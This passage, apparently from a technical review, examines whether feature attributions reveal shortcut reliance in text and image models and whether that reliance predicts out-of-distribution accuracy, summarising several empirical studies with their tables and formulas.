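This measure has the same meaning for every architecture, as it depends only on right and wrong answers. It also needs many labelled examples, although these come from familiar data, where labels already exist. Štefánik and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with rankings by accuracy on five OOD datasets, using Kendall's $\tau$:

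| Accuracy measured on | Agreement with the ranking by average shortcut reliance ($\tau$) |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the five OOD datasets | 0.76 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.76 means the two rankings agree on 88% of the pairs, and 0.09 means they agree on about 55%. Ranking models from different families by shortcut reliance can therefore give nearly the same order as ranking them by average OOD accuracy. However, the ranking by accuracy on familiar data agreed with the reliance ranking almost as well, and on NaturalQuestions the agreement was close to chance. The rankings differed most among the best models. T5-large was the most accurate on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its accuracy fell by an average of 4.7% where the shortcuts didn't apply, compared with 3.6% for ELECTRA-large.

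## Do attributions reveal the shortcut a model uses?

Ranking models by a factor assumes that their attributions reflect how much they use the shortcut. Singhal and colleagues didn't test this assumption separately. Other researchers have tested it by planting a shortcut during training, so that they know what the model depends on and can check whether the attributions point to it.

### Planted tokens in text classifiers

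Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in three datasets: SST-2 (short sentences from film reviews), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments). They invented tokens that don't occur in the data, such as "#0" and "#1", and built three kinds of shortcut from them:

- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
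- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have the same meanings, but only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

To plant a shortcut, they copied random examples, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label to match. This made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens alone into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the model had to use the combination.

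They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test examples where only the shortcut determined the label, models trained with it scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. On the ordinary test sets, planting the shortcut lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so a developer who looked only at ordinary test accuracy would hardly notice the shortcut.

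Their main measure is precision: if the shortcut has $k$ tokens, what share of the $k$ tokens with the highest attributions belong to it? They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. Averaged over the three datasets, precision was:

| Attribution method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
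| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 95% | 99% | 77% | 51% | 53% |
| Gradient times input | 43% | 45% | 43% | 100% | 60% | 87% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 43% | 45% | 43% | 100% | 78% | 86% |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 80% | 57% | 60% | – | – | – |
| LIME, 3,000 damaged copies | 99% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 78% | 77% |

Random scores would give about 3% to 6%, so every method provides some information about the shortcut. But the best method for BERT, which takes the length of the gradient vector at each token, was the worst for the LSTM. Integrated gradients also depended heavily on its settings. With BERT, it found the single token 80% of the time using the mask token as the baseline, but only 43% of the time using the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest for text. Explaining the probability instead of the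 logit lowered the 80% to 52%.

LIME was the most consistent method that Bastings and colleagues tested, and it usually ranked ahead of integrated gradients in Singhal and colleagues' comparison too. It still ranked two-token shortcuts poorly in long texts. For the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, a developer would have to read down to about the 97th token in LIME's ranking for BERT, on average, to find both tokens. Bastings and colleagues didn't test SHAP, and their results come from a single training run per model.

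These results are encouraging for shortcuts that consist of a single word, but most of the shortcuts in the ranking experiments are not single words. In the manager-and-athlete pair, the shortcut is that the hypothesis repeats part of the premise. Bastings and colleagues chose word-based shortcuts partly because highlighted tokens are well suited to showing them, and they doubt that people could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. A factor can add up the attributions on the shared words automatically, but it is unclear whether those attributions would be high because the words are shared or because of what they mean.

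Precision is also an easier test than ranking models, because it compares tokens within one input, while a factor compares amounts of attribution between models. Suppose one model depends entirely on "#0", and in another "#0" barely outweighs the rest of the review. An attribution method that puts "#0" first in both has 100% precision for both, even though one model relies on the shortcut much more than the other.

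### Shortcuts that a model ignores

For a ranking to work, the attribution on a shortcut must also be lower in models that don't use it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* tested this with image models. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photos of dogs, adding a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A model counted as relying on the signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. It counted as normal if no signal moved more than 10%.

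They compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the signal, using a similarity score where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. For images with the hospital tag, the scores were:

| Method | Hands: model relies on tag / ignores it | Knees: relies / ignores | Dogs: relies / ignores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
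| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass. On dog photos, the attributions highlighted the tag almost as clearly for a model that ignored it as for one that relied on it. The plain gradient even matched the ideal map better for the model that ignored the tag. A developer who saw only that model's map would wrongly conclude that it used the shortcut.

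The similarity score compares whole maps, so the total attribution on the tag might distinguish the models better. Still, this result is more worrying for factor ranking than low precision would be, because a ranking depends entirely on differences between models.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

In all the tests so far, the researchers knew which signal to look for, but a developer in a new domain may not. Adebayo and colleagues simulated the developer's situation by comparing the two kinds of model on images without the planted signal. If the models' attribution maps look alike, nothing in them would alert the developer to the shortcut. They conclude that the methods they tested are ineffective when the signal is unknown.

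Their numbers are less clear than this conclusion. For the tag, the similarity between the maps was 0.32 to 0.42 for all attribution methods except guided backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But they didn't compare two normal models. If those models' maps differ just as much, the difference doesn't indicate a shortcut.

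A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, gives more direct evidence. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw a type of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues warned half the groups about possible shortcuts. The median ratings for the model that relied on a shortcut were:

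| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad attributions | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

People tended to reject the model only when they had been warned and saw scores for named concepts, including the shortcut. Attributions might still help people choose between two models, even when they aren't enough to reject one. Without a warning, people who saw attributions gave the normal and faulty models median ratings of 4 and 3, while people who saw only predictions gave both a median of 4.

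Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supply the missing comparison with normal models. They trained 12 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, and collected 24 versions with defects. For each model, they measured how far its explanations on 50 ordinary images were from those of the normal models, relative to how far the normal ones were from each other:

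$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from the model to the normal models}}{\text{average distance between normal models}}.$$

A method detects a defect if the faulty model's average score is higher than that of every normal model. Denain and Steinhardt report detection rates, which correspond to these numbers of models:

| Defect | Models | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
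| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training that changes behaviour on nearly all images | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Label number printed on training images | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces in the training data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM uses the activations of the last convolutional layer to highlight large image regions that are important for the prediction. A backdoor is a hidden rule by which a small pattern of pixels triggers a wrong answer. All the methods detected most of the ten models in the first row, but most of those had noticeably lower accuracy on ordinary test images anyway. Of the other 14 models, whose defects mainly affect unusual images, integrated gradients detected five, guided backpropagation six and Grad-CAM four.

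The four models trained on images that included the label number come closest to having a shortcut in the sense used for language models. Integrated gradients detected all four on images without the number, and still did when Denain and Steinhardt measured distance in two other ways. This is an exception to the conclusion that attributions can't reveal an unknown shortcut. But the same method missed five of the six backdoors, and a developer who doesn't know the defect can't know which method will detect it.

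Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the explanations look most unusual on the images where the model goes wrong. For the backdoors, explanations from integrated gradients nearly always scored as more unusual on an image with the trigger than on one without. For images from the missing classes, most methods did little better than chance.

These tests are easy by design, so failures are more informative than successes. A developer rarely has a dozen normal models that differ only in their seed. Candidates with different architectures would have different explanations even without a defect, as in the cross-architecture rankings on PAWS. The score also shows only that a model is unusual, not that it generalises worse, and some of the detected models had been trained in ways meant to make them more robust.

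In *Distribution Shift Through the Lens of Explanations*, a 2022 talk at an ICML workshop, Steinhardt called the results of using explanations to predict behaviour under distribution shift "largely negative". However, according to the subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), some explanations "may be effective" for unknown shortcuts.

A factor designed for a named shortcut avoids the hardest part of this problem, since the developer only has to check for something specific. General factors such as SUM-DIFF don't avoid it, which may be one reason they did worse than probe accuracy on models with a single architecture. Steinhardt also describes a way to identify possible shortcuts from the data instead of the model. A language model describes how two datasets differ, and researchers look for possible shortcuts in the description.

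### Tracing a planted name through the model

The planted tokens in these text experiments were artificial and always matched the label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural shortcut, actors' names in film reviews. They had one actor's name appear in positive reviews and another's in negative ones, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small generative model from 2019, to classify reviews shortened to two sentences.

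The names had a large effect even when they were rare. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained the shortcut, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the "negative" actor. On negative reviews, the "positive" actor lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained the shortcut, the model misclassified nearly all reviews with a misleading name.

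Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find out how the name affects the answer. They ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name of the same length, then copied internal values from the second run into the first, one component at a time. If copying a component's value changes the answer, that component carries the effect of the name. They measured the change by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two labels.

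Early MLP layers, which process each token separately, added information to the tokens of the planted name. In the last layers, a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, carried this information to the position where the model gives its answer and pushed towards a label based on the name alone. Replacing a neutral name's internal values along this route with those of the planted name reproduced a little over half of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones.

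Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) turns this finding into an attribution method. It selects the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads whose output changes the logit difference by more than a threshold, and scores token $i$ by

$$\mathrm{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{H}} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot \mathrm{LD}\bigl(x_i^{l-1} W_{VO}^{l,h}\bigr).$$

Here $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention weight from the last position $T$ to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The vector $x_i^{l-1}$ represents the token as it enters the layer, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the matrix that turns this vector into the head's output, and LD is the logit difference that output would produce. For example, a token with a logit difference of 2.0 and an attention weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8 to the score.

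Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether each method's scores could distinguish the planted name from random names in 1,000 positive reviews. HTA and LIME separated them better than integrated gradients. HTA and LIME scored the planted name higher about equally often, but HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores relative to their spread, which makes it easier to set a threshold. HTA also needs only one run of the model per review, while LIME needs at least a thousand.

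This again tests a known shortcut, because the comparison looks only at names. It also uses absolute scores, so it ignores which label the name favours. However, the selected heads can be switched off to check the explanation directly, and few attribution results in this literature have such a clear test. Doing so cut the average accuracy drop caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with the original actors changed by less than a point. Nearly all the remaining drop came from the "positive" actor in negative reviews.

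HTA may suit the shortcuts in the ranking experiments less well. It shows the token at which the selected heads pick up information, which may not be the token the information came from. For the rating "4/10", HTA gives "10" the highest score because the model can't interpret the rating before that token. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a full stop could get a high score just because the model has gathered the meaning of the whole sentence there. In an entailment pair, information about repeated words might also end up on a separator, and a factor that sums attributions over the shared words would miss it.

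### Attributions during fine-tuning

A developer who trains the models could also watch the attributions change. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, proposes to measure how much they change with each epoch, or pass through the training data. He takes absolute attributions, scales them to add up to 1 on each example, and calculates the drift

$$D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\Bigl[1-\rho\bigl(\tilde E_t(x),\,\tilde E_{t-1}(x)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

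where $\tilde E_t(x)$ are the scaled attributions on example $x$ after epoch $t$, $P$ is a fixed set of 500 examples, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two lists. The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the first epoch at which the average drift over two epochs is no higher than the median drift of the whole run.

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small BERT-type models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on each of two datasets. He then repeated the training with 80% of the examples preceded by a token that matched their label. The share of attribution on this token peaked near the stabilisation point. Validation accuracy, measured without the token, stayed fairly high. DistilBERT's best accuracy on SST-2 was 89.9% after training with the token and 91.2% after training without it. The gap was larger on the other dataset (84.6% against 88.9%).

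The stabilisation point did not reveal the shortcut. It was epoch 3 in every run, with or without the planted token. The definition nearly guarantees this, because it returns 3 whenever drift falls steadily, whatever the model has learned. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If these fall steadily, their median is the average of $D_3$ and $D_4$, which is also the two-epoch average starting at epoch 3. The average starting at epoch 2 is higher than the median.

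The share of attribution on the planted token is more informative, but calculating it requires knowing which token was planted. It is also calculated with gradient times input, which ranked the single planted token first in only 29% of cases when Bastings and colleagues tested BERT on SST-2. Dhayalkar doesn't report OOD accuracy, so we don't know whether either quantity predicts it.

### Attributions on out-of-distribution inputs

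Factor ranking computes attributions on OOD examples, where they might be less faithful than on in-distribution data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested this with BERT on six sets of film, business and product reviews. They fine-tuned a model on each set and computed attributions on that set's test data and on two of the other sets. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is how much the probability of the predicted label falls when they remove the tokens with the highest attributions. They scaled it between 0 and 1 and averaged it over removals of 2% to 50% of the tokens.

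Chrysostomou and Aletras expected lower scores on OOD data but often found higher ones. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, integrated gradients scored 0.16 on Yelp, 0.22 on SST and 0.24 on IMDB. But random attributions also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, because the model's predictions were easier to disturb on the unfamiliar reviews, whichever tokens the researchers removed. They therefore recommend judging a method by how far its score exceeds the random one.

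By that standard, their published figures show little change between familiar and OOD data:

| Method | Average advantage over random, familiar data | Average advantage over random, OOD data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Attention scaled by its gradient | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Integrated gradients was only slightly better than random on either kind of data, so the shift to new data wasn't its main problem. Attention scaled by its gradient, which multiplies each attention weight by its effect on the output, was much better on both. Singhal and colleagues didn't include scaled attention in their rankings, and Chrysostomou and Aletras didn't test SHAP or LIME.

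The data in this test are also easier than HANS or PAWS. A model trained on one kind of review still classifies other reviews reasonably well, whereas models that follow a shortcut give confident wrong answers on some HANS and PAWS examples. Removing words from one of those examples can remove the overlap between its sentences, so a fall in the predicted probability wouldn't show whether the model needed those particular words or only the overlap.

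## Does relying on a shortcut lower accuracy on new data?

Even if a developer could measure heuristic reliance perfectly, ranking models by it would fail if the models that rely most on the shortcut weren't the least accurate on the new data. A simple formula, not taken from the literature, shows when this can happen. Suppose a model follows the heuristic on a share $r$ of the OOD examples and does something else on the rest. Let $a$ be the heuristic's accuracy on the OOD set and $b$ the model's accuracy when it doesn't use the heuristic. If the model is no more likely to follow the heuristic when the heuristic is right than when it is wrong, its accuracy is

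$$A = ra + (1-r)b = a + (1-r)(b-a).$$

Relying more on a shortcut lowers a model's accuracy on new data only if $b$, its accuracy on examples where it doesn't use the shortcut, is greater than $a$, its accuracy on examples where it does. Ranking models by $r$, the fraction of examples where they use the shortcut, also requires $b$ to be similar across them. For example, if $a = 0.5$, as in HANS, a model with $r = 0.6$ and $b = 0.95$ scores 68%, while one with $r = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$ scores 56%. The first model scores higher despite using the shortcut more often, because it is much more accurate on the examples where it doesn't use it.

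Which of two models ranks higher can also depend on the test set. The table adds a model with $r = 0.4$ and $b = 0.85$, under the assumption that each model's $r$ and $b$ stay the same on every test set.

| Heuristic's accuracy on the test set | $r = 0.6$, $b = 0.95$ | $r = 0.4$, $b = 0.85$ | $r = 0.4$, $b = 0.6$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 38% | 51% | 36% |
| 50% | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| 80% | 86% | 83% | 68% |

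The models in the first two columns are equally accurate when the heuristic is right 65% of the time. The one that relies less on the shortcut is more accurate below that point and less accurate above it.

In real models, $r$ and $b$ may be linked. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a finding by Murali and colleagues that models learned shortcuts that were easier to learn than the real feature. In most cases, the models' accuracy fell almost to chance when only the real feature was available. High reliance then comes with a low $b$, which makes a ranking by reliance more accurate. But in the paper's own experiments, a small amount of bias in the training data sometimes improved results on an unbiased test set. The paper's conjectured explanation is that an easy pattern can help training find a better solution.

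### Question-answering models

The formula also gives a way to measure reliance without attributions. The model's accuracy is $r + (1-r)b$ on examples where the heuristic is right and $(1-r)b$ on examples where it is wrong. The difference between the two accuracies is $r$ if $b$ is the same for both groups.

In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) measured such gaps for question-answering models trained on SQuAD. For each shortcut, they split the validation data into two groups at the threshold that gave the largest gap. To allow for sampling noise, they measured the gap as the distance between the two groups' confidence intervals. One group may be harder than the other, so they also measured the gap for human annotators. Humans showed a considerable gap only for answer length, probably because the exact start and end of a long answer are harder to identify.

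Štefánik and colleagues later compared ten models using the same approach, but reported the relative drop in accuracy. By the formula, this is $r/(r + (1-r)b)$, which depends on $b$ as well as $r$. With $r = 0.05$, the drop is 5.5% for a model with $b = 0.9$ and 8.1% for one with $b = 0.6$. A weaker model can therefore appear to rely more on shortcuts even when $r$ is the same. This may partly explain why their ranking of models by reliance agreed so well with accuracy on SQuAD itself, where the shortcuts should do little harm.

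They also trained RoBERTa-large on each OOD dataset and measured how much it relied on SQuAD's shortcuts. The table lists this reliance next to how well each dataset agrees with the ranking of the ten models by reliance.

| Dataset | Agreement between accuracy and reliance rankings ($\tau$) | Average drop for a model trained on this dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
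| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the agreement is 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, but the order of the datasets is the same.

Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD. The shortcuts probably work well in those two datasets, so $a$ should be high and reliance should do little harm. That fits the weak agreement on SearchQA, but agreement was strongest on TriviaQA. This is probably because the better models both rely less on shortcuts and answer better without them, so low reliance can accompany high accuracy without causing it.

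Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the two values are low because of the format of the datasets. SearchQA texts contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions texts contain references, so these datasets may mainly test how well a model handles these features.

Their published scores include a clear case in which the model that relied more on shortcuts was more accurate. They trained RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large themselves, and the base model relied more on all five shortcuts. It was less accurate on four of the five OOD datasets, by 2.9 to 8.0 points, but on NaturalQuestions it scored 62.8% and the large model scored 58.4%. The two models belong to the same family, so a difference in architecture is unlikely to explain this result.

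T5-large's lead over ELECTRA-large on NewsQA and NaturalQuestions is weaker evidence, because over three quarters of the difference between the two models' average drops comes from answer length. The answer-length difference may reflect how well the models handle difficult answers more than their reliance on a shortcut.

### Reducing reliance during training

A comparison of existing models can't separate the effect of reliance from that of general ability. Mikula and colleagues also tried to change reliance directly. They trained BERT-base on SQuAD with three methods, each aimed at one shortcut at a time:

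- Resampling repeats examples from the less common of the two groups until both are equally common.
- LearnedMixin trains the model together with a second model that uses the shortcut, so that the main model learns what the shortcut can't explain.
- Confidence regularisation trains the model to be less confident on examples that the shortcut solves.

These are the average changes in F1, a score that gives credit for partly correct answers, over the six shortcuts for which they report OOD results:

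| Method | AdversarialQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| LearnedMixin | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 | +2.3 |

Resampling was the only method that consistently lowered reliance on the targeted shortcut, and LearnedMixin lowered it most on average, but both worsened OOD performance on average. Confidence regularisation improved OOD performance, sometimes while increasing reliance on the shortcut. When Mikula and colleagues used it against the shortcut of choosing answers close to the question's words, the accuracy gap for that shortcut grew by 1.1 points and the average OOD score rose by 2.8.

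These results show that a method can reduce reliance on a shortcut without improving accuracy on new data, and that OOD scores can improve for reasons other than reduced reliance. They don't show that using a shortcut is good for a model. LearnedMixin often lowered performance on SQuAD too, so it may have reduced $b$ along with $r$. Most of the large changes were on NaturalQuestions, where accuracy was also least informative about reliance in the comparison of ten models.

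### Training models to use plausible words

Explanation regularisation tries to improve a model by making its attributions match a human rationale, the words that people mark as the reason for a label. For a film review, these might be "worth it". Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}},$$

where the first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises attributions that differ from the rationale, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. If reliance on irrelevant words causes failures on new data, this should help.

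In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this with a RoBERTa-type model on SST film reviews, and used four other sets of film, product and business reviews as OOD data. They guided one of three attribution methods: attention in the top layer, attention rollout (which combines attention across all layers) or gradient times input. They then used other methods to check whether the model had really changed which words it used. One of these was DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through the whole network.

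Joint training minimised the two loss terms together. Constrained training also required the explanation loss to stay close to its lowest achievable value. The match with the rationale is the probability that an attribution method scores a random rationale word above a random other word, so random scoring would give 50%. The F1 scores are averages over 15 training runs, and the last column is the mean of the four OOD sets.

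| Training | Match, guided method (before → after) | Match, DecompX | F1 on SST | Mean OOD F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | – | 57.5% | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 35.6% → 78.6% | 57.8% | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Joint, attention rollout | 27.9% → 28.7% | 57.4% | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Joint, gradient times input | 50.7% → 53.8% | 57.6% | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, top-layer attention | 35.6% → 87.6% | 56.8% | 94.5 | 89.8 |
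| Constrained, attention rollout | 27.9% → 89.1% | 81.3% | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Constrained, gradient times input | 50.7% → 81.5% | 64.8% | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Guiding the top layer's attention made that attention look much more human-like, but the DecompX attributions barely changed. The model could reduce the explanation loss in its last layer while the layers below still used the same words. A developer who checked only the guided attributions would wrongly conclude that the model now relied on better evidence.

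Joint training with top-layer attention still raised the mean OOD score by almost a point. An increase in reliance on plausible words can't easily explain this gain, because the other attribution methods showed little sign of such an increase. Ferreira and colleagues point out that much of the average gain comes from fewer runs generalising badly.

Only constrained training with rollout or gradient times input clearly changed the other attributions, and OOD scores fell in both cases. The paper concludes that relying more on plausible words doesn't seem to cause the OOD improvements. But SST scores fell too, with rollout losing 3.3 points on SST and 2.0 on the OOD sets, so strict guidance seems to have made the classifier worse in general. In terms of the formula, any benefit from using better words may have been smaller than the loss from using them less well.

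Ferreira and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to the developer's problem. They found no clear correlation between each trained model's OOD score and how well its attributions matched human rationales, on either familiar or OOD reviews. In-distribution accuracy didn't predict the OOD scores either. However, they had to use gradient times input on the OOD reviews, because DecompX needed too much time or memory for long texts. Bastings and colleagues had found gradient times input unreliable for BERT, so inaccurate attributions could partly explain the lack of correlation there. The experiments also cover only sentiment and one pretrained model, and they don't involve a known shortcut. A model can rely on the words people would choose and still misinterpret them, for instance by counting "good" as praise in "not good".

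Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) later studied more tasks and models in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They guided the last layer's attention in four models on 14 versions of six tasks. On average over three runs, guidance improved BERT on six of the 14 versions, Pythia on seven, ModernBERT on eight and GPT-Neo on six. The improvement was consistent across runs in five of BERT's six cases but in none of GPT-Neo's.

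In one clearly positive OOD result, guidance raised BERT's F1 on an argument-recognition task by 14% on new topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. The other three models didn't benefit on new topics. Since guiding the last layer can leave the rest of the model unchanged, BERT's gain doesn't show that it relied more on the rationales. Kamp and colleagues' results are consistent with explanation regularisation helping on some tasks and models, but they don't show a general link between plausible attributions and OOD accuracy.

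### OOD sets that suit the premise

The premise is most likely to hold on test sets built to defeat one heuristic, where $a$ is 0% on MSGS, about 31% on PAWS and 50% on HANS. A competent model should have a $b$ well above these values. Different versions of one pretrained model are more likely to have a similar $b$ than models from different families, which may be another reason factors did better with a single architecture.

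OOD sets collected for other purposes are less suitable, because the shortcut may work on many of their examples. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how mixing these examples with ones where the shortcut fails can hide failures. The researchers trained 710 models, from BERT to GPT-2, to recognise toxic comments in the CivilComments dataset. Over the whole OOD set of 52,823 comments, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. But the researchers found a subset of about 25,000 comments on which this relation was reversed, with a correlation of −0.3.

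The researchers chose the comments with an algorithm that searches for a negative correlation, so some reversal is expected. To guard against this, they tested the subset on models they hadn't used to select it. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was weakly positive in the comments that models most often misclassified, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

A shortcut is a plausible cause of a negative correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, but the correlation alone doesn't establish that a shortcut is the cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also produce this correlation.

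Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose a test for whole datasets. They argue that accuracy on an OOD set that reliably reveals reliance on shortcuts shouldn't have a strong positive correlation with in-distribution accuracy. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined fail this test. Passing it doesn't guarantee that a dataset reveals reliance on shortcuts, though. In Štefánik and colleagues' published scores, only 25 of 44 pairs of models rank in the same order on SQuAD and NaturalQuestions (one pair is tied on SQuAD), yet accuracy on NaturalQuestions barely predicts reliance on the five shortcuts.

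A developer who has named a heuristic can check part of the premise by applying the heuristic to the labelled examples and counting how often it is right. Ten examples give only a rough estimate. If the heuristic gets three right, the 95% Wilson interval for $a$ runs from 11% to 60%. A value in that range would be low enough for the shortcut to reduce accuracy in models that are right 90% of the time without it, but perhaps not in models that are right only 60% of the time.

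## Predicting which rule a model learned from its internals

Singhal and colleagues' method needs at least a few examples from the new domain, because it computes attributions on them. Predicting a model's behaviour on new data from its internal workings on familiar data alone would be more convenient. Li and colleagues tested this on hundreds of small Transformers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They chose training data that fit two rules equally well, then used each model's attention on familiar data to predict which rule it would follow on new data.

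### Counting brackets or nesting them

The models read a string of round brackets and classify it as valid or invalid. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols, and let the depth be $d(j) = o(j) - c(j)$. For a string of length $n$, the two rules are:

- **Counting rule:** the string is valid if $d(n) = 0$, so that it has as many opening as closing brackets.
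- **Nesting rule:** the string is valid if $d(n) = 0$ and $d(j) \geq 0$ for every $j$, so that no bracket closes before its partner has opened.

The counting and nesting rules give different answers for `())(()`. Its depth after each bracket is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The string is valid under the counting rule because the depth ends at zero, but invalid under the nesting rule because the third bracket has no earlier opening bracket left to close.

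In the training data, every valid example satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and every invalid example breaks both. The 1,000 OOD strings all satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule, so a model that follows the nesting rule scores 100% on them and one that only counts scores 0%.

Li and colleagues trained 270 Transformers on 200,000 strings of up to 40 brackets. Equal numbers of models had one, two and three layers. The models also differed in width, random seeds and weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small during training. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the OOD strings, 66 models scored exactly 0%, and 61 of those had one layer. Another 28 scored at least 90%, all with two or three layers. In the most extreme case, changing only a random seed moved a model's OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

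The right answer to every OOD string is "invalid", so a model could score highly without tracking nesting, by rejecting anything unlike the valid training strings. Li and colleagues observed that models tend to reject the OOD strings early in training, probably because the invalid training strings are much more varied than the valid ones.

### A pattern of attention on familiar strings

An attention head assigns weights to the tokens it takes information from, and the weights add up to 1. These models give their answer at a marker at the end of the string, so Li and colleagues examined which brackets each head attends to from there. They call a bracket a violation if the depth at that point is below zero. A hierarchical head is one that separates violations from other brackets in a consistent way on at least 80% of the strings that contain both. There are two types:

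- A violation-detecting head gives more attention to the violations.
- A sign-matching head gives more attention to the violations if the string ends below zero, and to the other brackets if it doesn't.

Some invalid training strings contain violations, so researchers can find these heads without OOD data. They do need to know the nesting rule to know which brackets to compare.

None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar data scored above 50% on the OOD strings. Only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had the head, so its absence predicts OOD performance less reliably than its presence. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a Transformer can check nesting even if it spreads its attention evenly.

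These percentages describe the models that Li and colleagues had already studied. For a stricter test, they fitted three predictors on some models and applied them to others. The first used the presence of a hierarchical head. The second was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) using five simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The third used only depth, width and weight decay. The score is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance.

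| Predictor | Random split of the models | New combination of depth and weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
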